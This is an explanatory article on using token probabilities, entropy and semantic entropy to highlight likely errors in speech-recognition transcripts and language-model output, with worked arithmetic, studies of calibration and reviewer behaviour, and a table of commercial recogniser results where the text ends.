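# Token probabilities as a guide to errors in speech transcripts and language model output

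## How a probability becomes a flag for a human reviewer

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in answer to a prompt. Both build their output from tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and compute a probability for each one. Since both make mistakes, an obvious use for these probabilities is to underline or colour the improbable words so that a person checking the text can look there first.

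Using probabilities to flag possible errors in transcripts dates from the 1990s, and its record is poor. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, found that such flags miss about half the errors of current speech recognisers. Whether they catch language model errors any better is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some terminology and a little arithmetic.

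### Two kinds of checking

A correct transcript gives the words the speaker said. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough error rates from about 2023–4. For English, they range from 1.4% of words on clean audiobook recordings to 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones. For Swahili, the figure is 51.2%. Some errors are obvious on the page, but others look right to a reader without the audio. In an example from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), a speaker read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and OpenAI's recogniser Whisper large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning fluent content that the audio, a source text or the facts do not support.

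A reviewer checking text from a language model has no recording to compare it with, and must use outside knowledge or a search to find errors such as false claims, invented citations or wrong numbers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied one version of this task. People without medical jobs read a model's answer to a medical question, with links and a search panel beside it, and then gave their own answer.

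### From raw scores to a highlight

In one common design of speech recogniser, an encoder network takes one set of sound features for every 10 milliseconds of audio and converts them into an internal representation. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, choosing each token based on the audio and the tokens already written. A language model does the same with a prompt in place of the audio. The two designs are converging. In the March 2026 rankings reported in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), six of the ten most accurate English recognisers use a pretrained language model as their decoder.

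At each step *t* the network computes a raw score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. (The recogniser that Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trained has a vocabulary of 5,000.) The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the token *y* that the system wrote,

$$p(y_t) = \frac{\exp(s_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v}\exp(s_t[v])}$$

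where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary.

Software usually stores the logarithm of this number, called the log-probability, because probabilities can then be combined by addition instead of multiplication. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 in natural logarithms, or −1 in base 2. Surprisal is the negative of the log-probability and is measured in bits when the base is 2. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 has about 0.01 bits, and one with probability 0.01 has 6.6 bits.

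Entropy measures the spread of probability across all possible next tokens, not just the one chosen. It is the average surprisal of those tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 2 bits when it is split evenly among four. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for reading model output closely, shows a position in a Gemini response with an entropy of 2.315 bits, about the same as for five equally likely tokens. The token Gemini wrote there had a probability of 11.76%, or a surprisal of 3.1 bits. Outsiders can often only estimate entropy. In late 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the computed figure is probably slightly low, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out.

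Reviewers read words, and a word may consist of several tokens. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021) uses the example of "good", which its recogniser writes as "go" plus "od". If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their mean is 0.75, their minimum is 0.6 and their product is 0.54. Software that marks every word below 0.7 would then mark "good" if it used the minimum or the product, but not if it used the mean.

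Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, compared rules for combining token probabilities into a word score on four sets of recordings. Adding the log-probabilities (equivalent to taking the product of the probabilities) or taking the minimum separated errors from correct words significantly better than averaging did. Words with more tokens were more often wrong, and averaging discards the number of tokens. Averaging is still common. Jia and Van hamme average the token probabilities, while Villavicencio and colleagues average the log-probabilities and compute the word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(average log-probability), which is about 0.27 for "good".

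The last step is to set a threshold, the score beyond which a word gets marked. Kuhn and colleagues put a wavy red underline, like a spellchecker's, beneath words that scored below it. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88 marked about 4% of words in their transcripts, and a threshold of 0.99 marked 13–21%. *LLMbench* leaves tokens above roughly 70% probability plain and shades the rest from pale yellow to deep red. Villavicencio and colleagues let readers move the threshold. The annotation tool in *onPanda* (2026) shows a probability colour under each token, and when the annotator clicks a better candidate, the model rewrites everything after that point.

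### Counting hits and false alarms

Someone has to label the errors before anyone can check whether the flags fall on them. For transcripts, a program does most of this by aligning the output with a human-made reference transcript and counting the substituted, inserted and deleted words. Word error rate (WER) is that count divided by the number of words in the reference, so 3 substitutions, 1 insertion and 2 deletions against a 100-word reference give a WER of 6%.

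The labels on individual words are less reliable than the total error count. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) pairs the reference "some things are worth noting" with the output "something worth nothing period". One alignment matches "worth" with "worth" and another matches it with "are". Both give five errors and the same WER, but the output word "worth" is correct in the first and an error in the second. Kuhn and colleagues expect such mislabelling to have little effect in a dataset as large as theirs, which has nearly 400,000 aligned word pairs. Deletions are a more serious problem, because a word that the recogniser left out has no score and so no threshold can flag it. Kuhn and colleagues and Jia and Van hamme both drop deletions from their tests, so their detection figures cover only errors that appear in the transcript.

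WER also gives every word equal weight. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes two recognisers that both scored near 10% WER on the same workplace recordings, although one preserved 87.3% of the exact values, such as file paths and phone numbers, and the other 78.8%. Flagging a wrong phone number helps a reviewer more than flagging a wrong "the", but none of the usual measures accounts for this difference.

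If we have labels showing which words are errors, we can measure a set of flags by its precision, the share of flagged words that are errors, and its recall, the share of errors that are flagged. If a paragraph contains four errors and the software flags five words, three of which are errors, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. Loosening the threshold so that the software flags more words usually raises recall and lowers precision.

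AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. If two errors have scores of 0.3 and 0.8 and three correct words have 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, there are six pairs. The error has the higher score in only one of them (0.8 and 0.6), so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

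### Calibration is a different property

Scores are calibrated if they match observed accuracy, so that 80% of words scored 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

Perfectly calibrated scores can still be useless to a reviewer looking for errors. If 940 of the 1,000 words in a transcript are correct and every word is scored 0.94, calibration is perfect, but the AUC is 0.5 because errors and correct words have the same score. If each correct word is instead scored 0.3 and each error 0.2, the scores are badly calibrated, but the AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.25 flags all 60 errors and no correct words.

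Calibration and ranking also diverge in real systems, though less cleanly. Jia and Van hamme trained a small add-on network to improve on a recogniser's raw softmax confidence scores. On clean audiobook speech, it cut the calibration error of word scores from 1.67% to 0.35% but made them worse at separating right words from wrong ones, lowering AUC from 0.931 to 0.899. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 was heavily overconfident on examination questions, with a calibration error of 0.331, but its probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.811.

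Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing them without changing that order does not change AUC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that no order-preserving correction of a single score can give a model discriminating power it lacks. This applies to corrections of the final word score, but a correction made earlier in the calculation can reorder words. When Oneață and colleagues rescaled the whole token distribution before computing entropy and summing it over each word, AUC on recorded talks rose from 0.776 to 0.835.

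For highlighting, how well the probabilities rank words determines which trade-offs between recall and precision are possible. Calibration helps with choosing the threshold in advance. Kuhn and colleagues found the threshold that best balanced precision and recall in each transcript, and the averages ranged from 0.55 for one commercial recogniser to 0.94 for another. A reviewer who uses a threshold of 0.7 with different products will therefore see quite different sets of words flagged.

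### Why flags get worse as systems get better

A flag is less useful when a transcript has fewer errors, even if it detects them equally well. For example, a flag might catch 65% of errors and wrongly mark 10% of correct words. In 1,000 words with 60 errors, it marks 39 of the errors and 94 of the 940 correct words, so its precision is 39/133, or 29%. In a better transcript of the same length with 10 errors, it marks 6 or 7 errors and 99 correct words. Precision falls to about 6%, and the reviewer checks about 15 false alarms for every error the flag catches.

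| Errors in 1,000 words | Errors marked | Errors missed | Correct words marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 166 | 89 | 75 | 69% |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 94 | 29% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 99 | 6% |

In general, with recall *r*, a false-alarm rate *f* among correct words and a share *e* of words that are wrong,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,e}{r\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

As *e* shrinks, the number of hits falls while the number of false alarms barely changes. To keep precision at 29% in the 10-error transcript, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to 1.6%.

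Improvements of this size do happen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that the Chinese company StepFun cut its recogniser's WER on one benchmark from 4.7% to 1.7% in a single release. If those percentages were the shares of wrong words in the output, the hypothetical flag's precision would fall from 24% to 10%.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as the system improves, but they may change. Figures from Oneață and colleagues suggest that some improvement in ranking may not be enough to maintain precision when errors become rarer. Their recogniser had a WER of 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 28.6% on recordings by volunteers. Ranking by summed log-probability was clearly better on the audiobooks, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.65. But the area under the precision-recall curve for errors,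 which roughly averages precision over all thresholds, was 0.22 on the audiobooks and 0.49 on the volunteers' recordings. Oneață and colleagues warn against comparing confidence methods across datasets because the number of errors differs and affects the scores.

When a transcript has fewer errors, the same signal is a poorer guide to where they are, but the words it leaves unmarked are more likely to be correct. Of the unmarked words, 2.4% are wrong in the 60-error transcript and 0.4% in the 10-error one, though most of that drop comes from the better transcript and would occur without the flag. Fewer errors also make the signal harder to test. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* gives no AUC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of questions because the two models gave too few wrong answers to estimate it.

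### Three links between a signal and a correction

A flag improves a text only if it marks an error, the reviewer's attention shifts to that error, and the reviewer then makes a correct change.

Detection studies test whether the signal marks errors. They need labelled output but no reviewers, and they report precision, recall and AUC. To test whether flags draw reviewers' attention, researchers can log which words people edit, which links they open and how long they stay on a passage. People might have noticed a flagged error unaided, so a better test shows some reviewers the error with a mark and others the same error without one. Testing whether reviewers make the correct change requires a controlled experiment that compares the accuracy of their finished work with and without highlights.

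Kuhn and colleagues did all of this in one project. With a moderate threshold, the odds that their 36 participants changed an error were 2.64 times higher if it was highlighted. But the participants removed about half of the errors both with and without highlights, and the difference was not significant.

The invented transcript with 60 errors shows how both results can be true. Suppose a reviewer working without marks fixes half the errors, or 30. With marks, the reviewer fixes 60% of the 39 flagged errors but only 30% of the 21 unflagged ones, because they read the unmarked text less closely. The total is again about 30. The marks have only moved the reviewer's attention from some errors to others, but they would appear to help if a study measured only edits to flagged words.

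Marking words in language model text can also lead reviewers to trust the unmarked words more. Villavicencio and colleagues compared 48 people who saw word-level highlights with 48 who saw none. Those who saw highlights agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the others, but about 65% of final answers were correct in both groups.

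## What a token probability measures in transcription and in open-ended text

The argument for using the same flags on both kinds of text begins with the fact that their token probabilities are calculated the same way. Malinin and Gales (2020) use a single formula for speech recognisers and machine translation systems in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, and it applies equally well to a chatbot. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the training examples. When the input leaves several continuations open, the network has to divide its probability among them, so whichever token it writes has a lower probability. A recogniser that cannot tell "fifteen" from "fifty" in a noisy recording may give each about 0.5. A language model whose training text never mentioned a minor official's birthday may spread its probability across many dates.

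Token probabilities still give some indication of errors in language model answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had six language models answer questions from five datasets and computed an entropy from the probabilities of whole sampled answers. Wrong answers tended to have higher entropy, which distinguished them from correct answers with an average AUC of 0.691.

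Speech recognisers and language models learn to predict different things. A recogniser trains on recordings paired with transcripts, so its probability for a word estimates how likely a transcriber would be to write that word for that audio. A reviewer also wants to know whether a transcriber would write that word, and can usually tell by replaying the audio. A language model trains mostly on text that people wrote for many reasons, and its probability for a word estimates how often such text would continue with that word. If 95% of the relevant text repeats a myth, a perfectly calibrated model gives the myth a probability of 0.95.

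### One reference against many valid outputs

Malinin and Gales write that a recording has only one correct transcription, while several translations of a sentence could be equally good. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives two reasons why translations vary. The same meaning can be phrased in many ways, some more literal than others. The source can also leave out something that the target language requires, such as a person's gender, which makes several translations plausible.

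Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured this variety using sentences for which several people had each written a reference output. They counted the edits needed to turn one reference into another and divided the average by the length of the references. This measure was much higher for English-to-German translation than for correcting the grammar of English sentences, and it was higher for longer sentences in both tasks.

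They then trained translation models and a grammar correction model with the same network design. The grammar correction model gave its best output a probability of 40% on average. In translation, the more the human reference translations of a sentence differed, the lower the total probability of the model's 100 most likely outputs (a rank correlation of −0.53). Grammar correction is a different task from transcription, but both have few acceptable outputs. The result suggests that low probabilities in open-ended text partly reflect how many good answers exist.

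Malinin and Gales compared speech transcription and translation by ranking outputs by uncertainty and scoring each ranking from 0% (no better than random) to 100% (the worst outputs ranked exactly first). Ranking by the log-probability of the output scored 66–72% on three sets of recordings, but only 46% for English-to-German translation and 39% for English-to-French. Some of that gap may come from the grading, because the automatic measure of translation quality counts words shared with a reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores lower. They did not try to detect errors in individual translated words, because labels that count valid rewordings as mistakes are meaningless.

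Entropy did worse than log-probability in both tasks, by 3–10 percentage points for speech and 13–18 for translation. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy also depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the system did not write. In translation, many of those tokens are acceptable alternatives, so they add noise.

The audio also makes it easier to detect input in the wrong language. When Malinin and Gales played French speech to their English recognisers, uncertainty separated it from ordinary English recordings almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. When they gave French sentences to their English-to-German translators, the AUC was between 0.19 and 0.27. The translators were less uncertain about French than about English because they copied the French words into the output with high probability. Disagreement among the ten translation networks distinguished the two languages better,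 with an AUC of up to 0.81, but an interface that reads probabilities from one network cannot measure it.

### From the probability of a wording to the probability of a meaning

A system that writes one token at a time gives a whole output *y* the product of its token probabilities. This is the chain rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x)$$

Here *x* is the audio or the prompt. Each factor depends on the tokens already written, whether or not they were right.

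The formula gives the probability of one exact wording. To get the probability of a meaning *c*, we have to add up all the wordings that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. In transcription, nearly all of that sum comes from one wording, because a paraphrase of what the speaker said is an error. The probability of the wording and the probability of the right answer are therefore nearly equal. In open-ended text, the two can differ greatly because many wordings can express the same answer.

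Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model begins with "The", "It" or "Australia's", each with probability 1/3. Whichever it picks, it then names Canberra with probability 0.95 and Sydney with probability 0.05, and all other tokens have probability 1. Each wording of the correct answer therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 0.95, or about 0.32, and the three together have 0.95. Now suppose the same model is asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and it begins with "Yes" with probability 0.95 and "No" with probability 0.05. The Wall is not visible from there, but many people believe it is.

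| | Capital of Australia | Great Wall from the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written | Canberra (right) | Yes (wrong) |
| Probability of first token | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Entropy over wordings | 1.87 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |

A threshold of 0.7 flags the first word of the correct answer but nothing in the false answer. Entropy over wordings also makes the correct answer look less certain than the false one. Summing the probabilities of each answer's different wordings removes the false alarm, but the two answers then get the same score.

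Splitting probability across wordings can also change which answer the model gives. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted names included "Saint" at 0.244, "C" at 0.131 and "St" at 0.115, and all its forms together had about 0.50. "Mos", a token from a competing answer, had 0.312. The model wrote "Mos" because it was the most probable token, even though the correct answer had more total probability. Flagging "Mos" would have been correct. But calculating the correct answer's total requires a list of its names, and a reviewer with that list would not need the flag.

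### How the inference from probability to error fails

The most common false alarm occurs when a model can word the same thing in several ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes token uncertainty as a mixture of uncertainty about what to say and how to say it. The same problem occurs in computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out that a model naming a new variable has many options, so any particular name gets a low probability, and a programmer may mistake the resulting highlight for a sign of a bug. In longer answers, the model can also choose what content to include. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a model rewriting a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. Both sentences can be true, and the low probability of either reflects only the order in which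 the model might present the facts.

The opposite failure occurs when the model has learned a falsehood as likely text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which a model may reproduce. Later training removes some of them, including common misconceptions. Highlighting low-probability words does not catch those that remain, as with the Great Wall, because the model has learned its training text accurately. Only a threshold above 0.95 would catch the "Yes", and it would also mark every correct word that scores below it.

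An early mistake can also give later mistakes a high probability. Suppose a model writes that a company was founded in 1987, with a probability of 0.4 for the year, when the true date is 1978. It continues, "and celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2012". The year 2012 follows from 1987 by simple arithmetic, so it might get a probability of 0.98 even though it is wrong. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted low-probability words will correct 1987 but leave 2012 in the text.

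Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, observed this pattern in long factual answers from open-weight Qwen3 models. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim in an answer and fell by half within one token, while the model's divergence from a larger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Depending on model size, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. In four models, fabrications that continued a run outnumbered those that started one by 10,900 to 2,858.

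The same thing should happen when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Yeom and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 20% of the tokens in such reasoning had high entropy and determined its course. If one of those tokens leads to an error, the final answer may repeat the last line of the reasoning with a probability near 1. An interface that hides the reasoning then shows the reviewer a wrong number with no mark on it. This is an inference from the chain rule, since Chakrabarti tested factual claims and not reasoning.

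A probability threshold cannot flag what a language model leaves out, just as it cannot flag words deleted from a transcript. For example, an answer about a medicine may list six side effects correctly but omit a dangerous interaction with alcohol. The word written in its place may have a lower probability because the model also gave some probability to the missing word, but a flag there would mark a correct word. Someone checking a transcript can hear the missing word on the recording, but someone checking the answer has no similar record of everything it should contain.

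Some errors are in a specific token, but the low-probability tokens are elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues show a code suggestion that had 1 where the program needed −1, but the highlights based on token probability fell on the function's name, which was fine and could have been almost anything. Errors of logic may not be in any single token. A report can state two true facts in ordinary words and wrongly join them with "therefore", which may be the most likely word in that position.

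Errors of intent depend on what the user meant, which may not be in the text. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition of an error because nobody can identify them from the prompt and response alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in that answer may be true and every token probable.

### What semantic entropy repairs

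Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to deal with the choice of wording. The method has three steps.

1. Put the same question to the model several times, varying only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model judges. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group.
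3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, semantic entropy can be calculated from the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well. If seven of ten answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten have the same meaning, it is 0, even if their wording differs.

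Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy raised the average AUC from 0.691 to 0.790. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, but the improvement suggests how much differences in wording had made errors harder to detect.

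Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement and can go wrong. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

Measuring semantic entropy takes more steps for longer texts. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke each one into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to every question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This gives each claim a score, which an interface could use to highlight a sentence or clause, but the score does not identify the wrong word. It also requires many extra model calls, whereas a token probability requires almost no extra computation.

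Resampling also cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address consistent mistakes learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning. Ten sampled answers to the Great Wall question would mostly be yes. Resampling can also miss an omission if every sample leaves out the same thing.

The method also gives a weaker signal for errors that follow other errors. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that came straight after another unsupported claim than for those that began a run. The comparison included only unsupported claims, so the later ones might still have higher entropy than true claims do.

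### Why training produces plausible errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would produce falsehoods after pretraining, its first and largest round of training, even if every sentence in the training text were true. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the core of the proof, which uses the model's own probability to detect errors.

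Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A classifier has to tell them apart in a test where half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If this classifier gets a share err<sub>iiv</sub> of the items wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), the model's rate of generating errors, err, satisfies

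$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives them. It is small in a calibrated model.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. When it rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must put about as much probability below the cut-off as those texts have in the training distribution. Little of this probability can go to valid texts, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

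A model generates errors wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Birthdays are an example because, unlike spelling, they have no pattern that a network can learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

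The 2025 paper also argues that models keep guessing after pretraining because most tests reward it. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess always has the better expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

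The theorem derives generated errors from the failures of a probability threshold, but it does not prove that token flags must fail. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the true date along with all the false ones. That is a mistake under the proof's definition, but it would suit a reviewer well. If the model wrote any of these dates as a day and a month, the token probabilities would be roughly 0.03 and 0.08, and every threshold in ordinary use would flag it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, as would be expected if its probability were spread widely. Token probabilities ought therefore to catch errors about one-off facts, at least in a calibrated model.

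That condition may not hold for the models people use. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Yeom and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong first token rose with model size in models trained to follow instructions but stayed flat in models that had only been pretrained. The scoring argument explains why a model gives a date instead of saying that it does not know, but not whether the date gets a high or low probability.

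The theorem also doesn't show where an error is in a response. It treats a response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty. A reviewer needs a different kind of evidence to judge individual words.

### Where transcripts and open-ended text overlap

A recording can have more than one correct transcription. A transcriber may write "OK" or "okay", "20" or "twenty", and may keep or drop an "um". If a recogniser divides its probability between two spellings, the word will be flagged even though nobody needs to change it. Recognisers also leave words out, and they can invent text, as Whisper did with the sea monkeys. They can also follow a misrecognised word with others that fit that word but not the audio, and the growing use of language models as decoders may make this more common.

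Some language model tasks are close to transcription. Copying an invoice number out of a document, for example, has one right answer and a source to check it against. Translation is an intermediate case, since many wordings are acceptable but the source text fixes the meaning. If the reasoning in this section is right, token probabilities should be most useful for flagging errors in the invoice number and least useful for an essay, where the wording is free and the reviewer has to find the evidence.

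## Tests of speech-recognition confidence against known errors

If transcription is the easier case for token probabilities, they should perform best in tests on transcripts. Recognisers and the way software computes their confidence scores have both changed completely since the first of these tests.

### Scores from competing hypotheses

Recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s had separate components. An acoustic model estimated *P*(*A*|*W*), the probability of the sounds *A* if the speaker had said the words *W*. A language model estimated *P*(*W*), the probability of those words in general. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, combine the two into a probability for each sentence that the recogniser considered:

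$$P(W \mid A) \approx \frac{P(W)\,P(A \mid W)}{\sum_k P(W_k)\,P(A \mid W_k)}$$

Here *k* runs over all the candidate sentences. A word's confidence score is its posterior probability, the total for all candidates that have the word in that position:

$$P(w \mid A) = \sum_{W \ni w} P(W \mid A)$$

In one example, a speaker said "I'm doing fine". The most probable of ten candidates was "I do inside", at 0.16, which has every word wrong. Adding up the probabilities of the candidates that share a word in the same position gives 0.45 for "by" in first place (six candidates), 0.49 for "doing" in second (seven) and 0.28 for "fine" at the end (three). Taking the most probable word in each position gives "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three. The wrong word, "by", scores higher than the correct word "fine", so any threshold that flags "by" also flags "fine".

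Mangu and colleagues grouped the competing words by position in what they called a confusion network. Each position can include an empty word, whose probability is the total for all candidate transcripts that have no word there. If "not" has a probability of 0.4 and the empty word has 0.6, the recogniser writes nothing, but software can still mark the gap as doubtful. Older recognisers could therefore give a score to a word they had left out.

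Wessel, Macherey and Ney (1999), in *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, found that these posteriors clearly outperformed measures such as the number of hypotheses competing at a given moment. However, the posteriors were too high. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) explains that the candidates cover only a fraction of all possible sentences, so the listed words receive probability that belongs to unlisted ones. To correct this, Evermann and Woodland (2000) converted posteriors into confidence scores with decision trees, and Li, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation*, trained neural networks on the whole set of competing words.

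### Why end-to-end recognisers are overconfident

An end-to-end recogniser is a single network that converts audio directly into text. The simplest confidence score comes from the softmax probabilities of its tokens. For Whisper, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, got the best results by giving each word the lowest probability among its tokens:

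$$c(w) = \min_{t \in w}\, p(y_t)$$

These scores tend to be too high, and the usual explanation is how the network is trained. The training penalty for each token is the surprisal of the correct one, and no part of training compares the score with whether the word was right. Even after the network ranks the correct token first, it can reduce the penalty by raising that token's probability closer to 1, and a large network can do this for nearly all its training transcripts. It then gives similarly extreme probabilities to wrong tokens when it transcribes unfamiliar audio.

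The decoder also relies on the words it has already written, so a common phrase can get a high probability even if the sound is unclear. *Confidence scores in speech recognition* (2026), a guide from the transcription vendor Soniox, warns that a common word that replaces a rare name often scores high, and that a wrong digit may too. A reviewer would particularly want to find these errors.

Some correct tokens get scores that are too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and then picks the one with the best total score. That transcript may include tokens that were not the most probable at their own step. Jia and Van hamme point out that a token ranked *r*th cannot have a probability above 1/*r*. A correct token that ranked third therefore scores at most 0.33, so most thresholds will flag it as a possible error.

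Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. It divides the raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_T(y_t) = \frac{\exp(s_t[y_t]/T)}{\sum_v \exp(s_t[v]/T)}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. If only two tokens are possible and their raw scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.88 at *T* = 1 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. Engineers choose *T* by trying values on labelled recordings.

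Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested the confidence of a mid-sized Whisper model on 400 sentences mixed with noise at 29 levels. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels stronger than the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7. They then trained one small network to pick out tokens whose probabilities were probably too high and another to choose a temperature for each.

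This cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors to 6.6%. It barely improved the separation of correct tokens from wrong ones, though, so a reviewer would see more accurate confidence scores but nearly the same highlights. At the threshold where the share of errors missed equals the share of correct tokens flagged, both fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

### Nine recognisers and 394,348 word pairs

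In the broadest recent test, Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers. They aligned the 810 transcripts with the reference transcripts to get 394,348 word pairs. For each transcript, they used the confidence threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The table gives averages for each system.

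| Recogniser | WER | Threshold | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
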